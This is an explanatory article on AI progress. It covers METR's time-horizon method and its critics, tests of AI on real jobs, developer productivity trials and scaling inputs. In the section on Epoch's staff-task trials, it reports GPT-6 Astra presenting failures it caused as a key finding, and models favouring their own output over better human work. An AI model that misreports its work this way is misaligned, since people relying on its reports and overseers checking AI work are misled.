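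The researchers then timed skilled people on the tasks. Most of these people were programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists with about five years' experience, and the group made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

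Each model attempted each task about eight times. To turn the successes and failures into a horizon, METR fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses in its index, so the predicted chance of success is 50% when a task is exactly as long as the horizon. The main difference is that Epoch infers a test's difficulty from how badly models do on it, while METR bases difficulty on how long the task takes people.

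Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a sixteenfold drop. The long tasks are also 16 times as long, so the odds fall in proportion to length, which means that a is 1 (using natural logarithms). Starting from half an hour, the odds have to fall by a factor of four to become even, so the task has to be four times as long. The horizon is therefore two hours. When a is 1, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t), which gives these predictions:

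| Task length for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is only half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon, because tasks must be a quarter as long to raise the odds of success from even to 4 to 1. A 99% chance of success requires odds of 99 to 1, which limits tasks to just over a minute. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4 to the power of 1/a. A flatter curve has a smaller a, which widens the gap. If a is 0.8, the 50% horizon is divided by 5.7. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, and there were too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

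### From two seconds to twelve hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Between those two models, horizons doubled every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did this in only two of 32, although it gave up too early more often. The tasks o1 failed were also harder.

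In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the task set, removed 15 and corrected others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, revised tasks | Uncertainty range, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
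| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row is a corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had put at about 14.5 hours in February, with a range of 6 to 98. The correction also lowered Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to 4.9. METR's January revision had lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so recent progress looked faster even though the models were the same. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR hadn't retested the earliest models and reused their old estimates.

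Even the revised set of tasks was soon too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR needed much longer ones. METR's trend line leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents, uses the same rule for its own projections. The last model on the old graph was Claude Mythos, in May 2026.

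### The update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published a new version. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace of doubling every seven months.

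This counts against the prediction that growth would soon level off, which *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* made from METR's earlier data. A milder slowdown is harder to rule out. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is also longer than the 89 days METR had calculated for the period since 2024. But the January revision had moved METR's figure by 20 days just by changing the tasks, so a 21-day difference between two task sets is weak evidence of a slowdown.

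The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, which METR chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

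Models have nevertheless improved at designing them. A year ago their designs were "clearly below the bar", in METR's words, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar and still not be worth using. Nobody knows how far apart the two grades are, so they don't show how fast the models improved. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

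Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the December 2024 review asking whether AI progress was slowing, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. The result fits the view that training mostly improves work with checkable answers, which is also the kind of work the doubling time describes. The 3.6-month doubling time may not apply to the quality of a model's research ideas, and there may be no sensible way to define a doubling of that quality. But the judgement tasks don't show that progress on research ideas has stalled, either. It would help to know how often a competent engineer from outside METR could design an evaluation that its staff would want to use.

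### Tidy tasks and messy ones

The most common objection to time horizons is that the tasks are too clean. The instructions are complete, nothing changes while the model is working, and a program can check the answer. Programmers' everyday work meets these conditions much less often.

Kwa and colleagues anticipated the objection and scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real software projects, and found that horizons doubled even faster, about every 70 days.

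These are good replies to the claim that progress is confined to toy problems, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. The authors also accept that the trend could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job. If messiness always shortened the horizon by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected and real work would lag by a fixed number of doublings. At the current pace, a factor of ten would mean a delay of a year. The reply fails if the factor is growing, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that it is, using horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

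### How uncertain the hours are

METR's range for the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 fails half the time runs from most of a working day to more than a working week and a half. The range is wide because METR needs plenty of failed tasks to find this length, and its set had few that Opus 4.6 never solved. The estimate therefore depends on extending the fitted curve to lengths with little data.

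METR fits a single curve to very short tasks and much longer ones that behave differently. This is a defect, because a model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves. Lewis describes editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed, which lowers its horizon by about 25%. With a perfect record on short tasks, the best-fitting curve starts higher and drops more steeply, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

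The task lengths are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and the other lengths were estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all 228 tasks have a length supplied by an expert instead of a usable measurement. Long tasks are hard to measure because timing people on them is expensive and people often fail them.

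Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the doubling time. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, each horizon is half as long as it should be, but the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

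If METR's most skilled people tended to do the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data and has asked METR for it.

So the trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it. Kwa and colleagues had already reached that view for another reason. An unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon at once, so models can still be compared, but only if they are all measured on the same tasks. The January revision showed that a new task set can change even the trend.

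### Whether each doubling is equally hard

On a graph with a logarithmic axis, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because each is a tenfold increase. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked whether the two steps are equally difficult for AI, using METR's results for 26 models on its 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to the results and shared by all the models.

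The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI was close to straight for most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This curve also predicted results that weren't used to fit it better than METR's did, which is a strong reason to believe the flat stretch is real.

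Lewis found a related problem among the shorter tasks. METR's set combines 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less with a main group that starts at about a minute. Progress appeared to speed up in 2024, around the time models had mastered the shortest tasks and moved on to the main group. If the main group distinguishes more sharply between stronger and weaker models, steady improvement would look like acceleration.

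Both findings make the growth of horizons up to 2024 harder to interpret, but they do little to explain what came next. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, mostly across the flat stretch, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, or about fourfold a year. It then rose from one hour to about 12 in the following year, when growth should have slowed if that stretch had caused the earlier fast growth. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 would be a fivefold rise. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth.

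Lewis disputes the exponential trend in METR's time horizons, or at least what people infer from it. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen in a fairly straight line, with one upward bend in 2024. Every six percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so a rise of 30 points is about five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. This is largely because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If models complete the same number of additional tasks each year, the horizon doubles at a constant rate, so the same results can be plotted as linear progress or exponential growth.

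Lewis suggests that the exponential trend comes from how people work. The time someone needs for a task rises steeply as the task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the times tables can answer a multiplication question instantly, but might need weeks of study to solve one question from a mathematics PhD exam. A doctoral student could solve it far sooner, but we wouldn't usually call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. Treating hours as units of capability gives odd results for AI too. On METR's corrected figures, which Lewis uses, the horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so that single update would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

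This seems right about capability, since no measure of it has a unit that is the same size everywhere. But the hours are still meaningful. METR timed the people separately from testing the models, and the models' success didn't have to track human time so closely. Someone who pays for work by the hour may also care more about hours than about an abstract scale. And the choice of axis matters less for a slowdown than for most other questions. A constant doubling time and a constant yearly gain in score describe the same steady progress, and both graphs would bend if models started to master fewer new tasks each year.

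### What a horizon says about replacing a worker

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person eight hours. METR doesn't count how long the AI takes, which may be much less, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for eight hours. Nor does it mean that an agent works well for eight hours and then starts to fail. Zhao tested a related assumption, that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps requested lowered the average accuracy on the steps that both versions shared.

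A success rate of 50% is also ambiguous, because a model might complete half the tasks every time or every task half the time. METR's data are closer to the first case. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An employer who can learn which tasks a model handles will therefore find it far more dependable on those tasks than the 50% suggests, but a second attempt at a failed task is less likely to succeed than the 50% suggests.

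METR timed skilled people who had no background knowledge of the particular task, and who usually weren't the people whose jobs are at stake. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few problems from their own software, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times predicted. If that ratio held more widely, the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours for an employee who knows the code. The 12-hour figure is more relevant to a company hiring a freelancer for a self-contained job, while the shorter range is more relevant to one thinking of replacing an experienced employee. The 80% horizon also matters in the second case, since someone has to find and correct the failures.

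Jobs also include deciding which tasks are worth doing, which time horizons don't measure. METR itself doesn't assume that a model that performs well on tasks can replace workers. In September 2026, it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on its strong result in one test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

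## How AI performs on real work

Tasks in METR's main set come with complete instructions, and a program marks the result, but few jobs are like that. The person asking may not know exactly what they want, and some of the facts may be in old emails or known only to a colleague. It may take months to learn whether a decision was right, and whoever uses the result decides if it is good enough. When the best models could do roughly hour-long test tasks half the time, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* posed the puzzle of why billions of people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

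In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, an AI agent gave a correct but inadequate answer. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale was delayed. Anna hadn't asked about that, but a good accountant would have told her. The test has 50 such cases, with 1,789 files in total. Surge sells training data and tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding things that models can't do, but the omitted deadline is a fair example of one.

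### What an employer or client would accept

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own tasks. The agents failed all of them. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in that month's *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

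Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one of the serious errors, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the tested models to so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

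The next round came out on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for plans to have AI check AI.

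The word "none" makes the result sound worse than it is. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that AI learns to do, the test will contain only failures, however much of the job AI has taken over. The test is also small, covers one organisation's work, and was marked by people whose own jobs are in question. The 17-point difference between two models with nearly the same index score is harder to dismiss, and suggests that the index is a poor guide for employers choosing a model.

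The Remote Labor Index is a larger test, using 240 freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. In one, the client wants a digital model of an existing engagement ring. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

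The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark. The best result therefore rose about sixfold in nine months, from about six projects to 39, but the top agent still failed on the other 201.

AI scores much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from real occupations. Professionals compare a model's output with an expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI said these professionals had rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the expert's in about 71% of comparisons, while the best rate on the Remote Labor Index was still below 10%. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and how they are set. GDPval gives the model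 a complete brief and the files it needs, whereas the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects may require several kinds of software and a result that works as a whole.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval chooses fields by their share of the economy, although AI's impact is concentrated in a few. They built their own test, GDPx, from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Their approach is sensible for tracking the leading models, but it doesn't measure how much of the economy those models could automate, which was the subject of the companies' promises. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx despite being weak at software engineering, so even tests of realistic work differ in which model they rank first.

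The client's standard is unusually clear in software, where a project's maintainer either merges a proposed change into the program or doesn't. According to the title of a March 2026 note linked in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. A change can work and still be hard to read or clash with the rest of the code. In October the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Much weaker models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. FrontierCode's problems may also be harder, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole difference.

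### Whether AI makes developers faster

An agent that fails half its tasks can either save or waste its user's time. METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

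This result is out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that AI coding tools don't help. METR's follow-up suggests that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR now considers the trial's design unreliable and doesn't treat the raw figures as a measure of the effect.

The first is selection. Developers who took part risked having to do any given task without AI, so some declined to join, or kept back particular tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. The data therefore leave out the tasks on which AI was likely to save the most time. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take five and a half hours with AI instead of six, and the measured saving is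 only 8%.

Developers also now run several agents at once. If a developer uses three agents to finish three tasks in an hour, timing each task separately counts that hour three times. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show, and it is looking for other ways to measure it, such as automated analysis of records of agents' work. The size of the change from 2025 is unclear, although its direction is fairly clear.

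### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

AI companies have the best data on this because they can see what happens to the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI published figures in September and November 2026. For the September figures, it says it used an AI agent to sort the tasks by how long a person would need and whether the attempt succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, though agents often had human help on the longer tasks.

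The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users.

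OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. They may have learned which jobs agents are good at, which would raise the success rate without a better model. They may also have grown more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, who had asked for at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If tasks of the same length, such as four-hour jobs, also became vaguer and messier, the figures understate the improvement.

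OpenAI's staff value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent said they would, hypothetically, give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. The developers METR studied in 2025 thought they were faster when they were slower, which is a reason not to take such answers literally. But those developers weren't giving their tools several jobs at once, and an agent that fails more than half the time may still be worth having if a failed attempt takes only a minute of its user's time. Staff interviewed for the November post still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

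### From 26.7 hours to 12 minutes

The writer Ramez Naam has used the companies' data to challenge METR's graph. He estimates that the best AI on 1 September 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on benchmarks. For real work, he puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The Google figure comes from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a public document about the model's design and testing, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to 13 October.

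At 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes, the horizon of the leading model at the time was 133 times OpenAI's and, before rounding, 177 times Google's. But OpenAI's and Google's staff were mostly using their own companies' models. When Naam compares like with like, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. About three-quarters of the headline gap therefore comes from comparing different models, not from real work.

Naam calculated the 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure it. Since 50% horizons have usually been four to six times as long as 80% horizons, his figure implies that AI can do tasks of 107 to 160 hours half the time. METR's old trend line left out any model above 16 hours. David Rein of METR said of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was only 12 hours, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", as Understanding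 AI reported. Naam's conversion extends the trend far beyond the measurements, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

One of the three objections Naam's addendum addresses is about the use of the index, which covers mathematics as well as programming. OpenAI's models are particularly good at mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall at launch but 164 for software. Two points are about five or six weeks of progress at the recent pace. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that changes a horizon by a factor of about 1.3, so using the software score would only slightly narrow the 33-fold gap.

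Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain why the ratio drops from 133 to 33 when the models match, but not why it is still as high as 33. Naam complains, with some justice, that outsiders can't check how well Claude does on Anthropic's own work, because the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic does say that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. An agent could lead a task in this sense and still fail it by OpenAI's standard.

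The third objection, about impossible tasks, is much stronger than it sounds. METR's tasks all have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in someone else's system, or to make a wrong idea work. Suppose 15% of requests are like this. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed at 80 of every 85 possible ones, or 94%. On the curve in the previous section where the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon. Impossible requests would therefore cut the measured 80% horizon to a quarter of its true length. If they made up more than 20% of requests, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

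The definition of success also differs. Nobody can interrupt the agent during a METR task, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may step in because the agent is stuck, but also because they have changed their mind or are in a hurry. The November figures don't count any of these runs as unassisted successes.

Perhaps the largest difference is whose hours are counted. METR times skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on a few problems from METR's own software. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for researchers who know their systems well, a job that takes those researchers 12 minutes would take METR's outsiders 1 to 3.6 hours at the same ratio.

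| Comparison at 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model's benchmark horizon ÷ horizon on real work | 133 | 177 |
| Same company's model on both sides | 33 | 41 |
| Same, with tasks 5 to 18 times as long for outsiders | 2 to 7 | 2 to 8 |

The last row is only an illustration, since METR's ratio comes from a few problems and the companies' estimates may already assume that an outsider does the work. But the remaining gap is small enough that impossible tasks could explain much of it. Naam's figures are therefore weak evidence that models are 100 times less capable than benchmarks suggest.

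They are better evidence about what an employer can expect. Employees do know their systems, people do ask for impossible things, and a manager whose agent fails doesn't much care which was responsible. Anyone who left an agent alone for three days because it had a 26-hour horizon would be badly disappointed. Naam is right on this practical point, and the results from Epoch and the Remote Labor Index support it.

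### A gap in level or a gap in growth

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. A widening gap matters more to the question of a slowdown than a constant one, because it means that progress is slower on real work than on benchmarks, not just delayed.

Most of the evidence can't distinguish between these possibilities. Google's model card gives Naam one figure, for one date. FrontierCode 2.0 is only weeks old. The leading score in Epoch's rounds rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, but two rounds less than a month apart hardly make a trend. The Remote Labor Index covers most of a year, and its sixfold rise counts against the idea that progress is confined to benchmarks, but nobody knows how to convert that rise to hours.

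OpenAI's success rates can be converted, at least roughly. In March, going from tasks of two to four hours to tasks of four to eight cut an agent's odds of success by half. In October it cut them by only a little over a third. Taking the middle of each band as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and applying METR's formula gives these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
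|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows 3.8-fold in seven months. The 50% horizon grew somewhat less than that, but faster than the older pace of doubling every seven months. The 80% horizon hardly changed. So the same data can support or contradict Naam, depending on how reliable the work has to be.

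The 80% figures are uncertain because the curve for each date is fitted to only two points and extended well below two hours, to tasks that neither band covers. Still, the October result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which raised the 50% horizon, while the 80% horizon plausibly stayed low because a share of failures persisted on tasks of every length. Some of those failures may be requests that nobody could have met, which a better model would not fix. Others may come from missing context or poor judgement, the weaknesses that Epoch's staff found.

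The level gap is thus well established for unassisted work, though its size depends on whose hours one counts. A growth gap is plausible at high reliability but unproven elsewhere. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew from 16 minutes at METR's pace, it would reach an eight-hour day in about a year and a half. At the pace it seems to have kept from March to October, getting there would take nearly eight years.

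## What could slow progress and what could speed it up

Whether OpenAI's agents become able to do a full day's work reliably in a year and a half or in nearly eight years depends on which inputs improve models and whether companies can keep supplying more of them. The main inputs are computing power (compute), data, and research into better methods.

### Why falling returns don't have to slow progress

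Critics who say that scaling brings diminishing returns are right, and the scaling laws have implied as much since 2020. The law for compute links a model's prediction error to the compute that went into training it:

error = E + A × C^(−0.05)

C is the compute. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure what a novelist will name the next character). The rest of the error is reducible, and A sets its size. The exponent depends on the data and the training method, but Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a value of about 0.05 for language models in their 2020 paper.

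Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute.

Returns on compute diminish sharply. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes nine more units and removes 0.11 of the error, while going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more and removes slightly less. But whether progress slows over time depends on how fast compute grows, as a comparison of two imaginary developers shows.

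| Year | Compute, growing tenfold a year | Reducible error | Compute, growing by 9 units a year | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.79 | 19 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 28 | 0.85 |

Diminishing returns alone don't predict a slowdown. Progress can stay steady if spending grows tenfold every year, or nearly stop if spending levels off. Someone predicting a slowdown also has to show that the inputs will stop growing exponentially, or that researchers will run out of ways to get more from them.

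A small fall in error can also matter a great deal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the errors of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models hadn't trained on. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, measures error by log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the word fragment that actually comes next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the models typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. The model that does original mathematics is therefore only seven percentage points ahead of GPT-4 on this measure, although reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves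 out, must also have contributed to its mathematical ability.

### Data, chips, power and money

Text seemed likely to run short before other inputs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion word fragments of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text, have models write more, or rely on reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts. It was reasonable to doubt that these substitutes would be good enough.

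OpenAI's figures are the best evidence so far on the pace of pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from a secretive company. His title seems right about 2026, but the slower line falls by only about 0.07 over its three years or so, no more than the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The people who told reporters in late 2024 that pretraining was disappointing were probably describing it accurately, but they or their readers were wrong to assume that it would stay that way.

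The new trend covers less than a year and comes from one company's code. AI companies have worked hardest on code, which is unusually easy to generate and check, so a shortage of good text could still hold models back in other subjects. Pachocki is more hoping than forecasting when he says a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Chips and electricity are harder to replace. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip manufacturing would be the tightest constraints. Such a run would use roughly 10,000 times as much compute as Epoch estimates for GPT-4. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that increase would cut the reducible error by 37%.

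Companies are much further from that ceiling than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, who led the scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also said that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

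The scaling law makes this believable. 10^26 operations is less than five times the compute that Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-4. Five times the compute would cut the reducible error by about 8%, a step like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Yet METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If Kaplan's figures are right, better methods, including reinforcement learning, must account for most of that increase, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the figures.

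Chips still matter. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, most of which fail, and the experiments need chips even when the final training run is modest. A shortage of chips or power would slow progress by delaying discoveries, and this delay wouldn't show up in the size of the largest training run.

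Revenue has been growing faster than the other inputs to AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. Compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, so revenue could pay for compute to keep growing at that rate or faster. But part of the acceleration in revenue comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company sped up.

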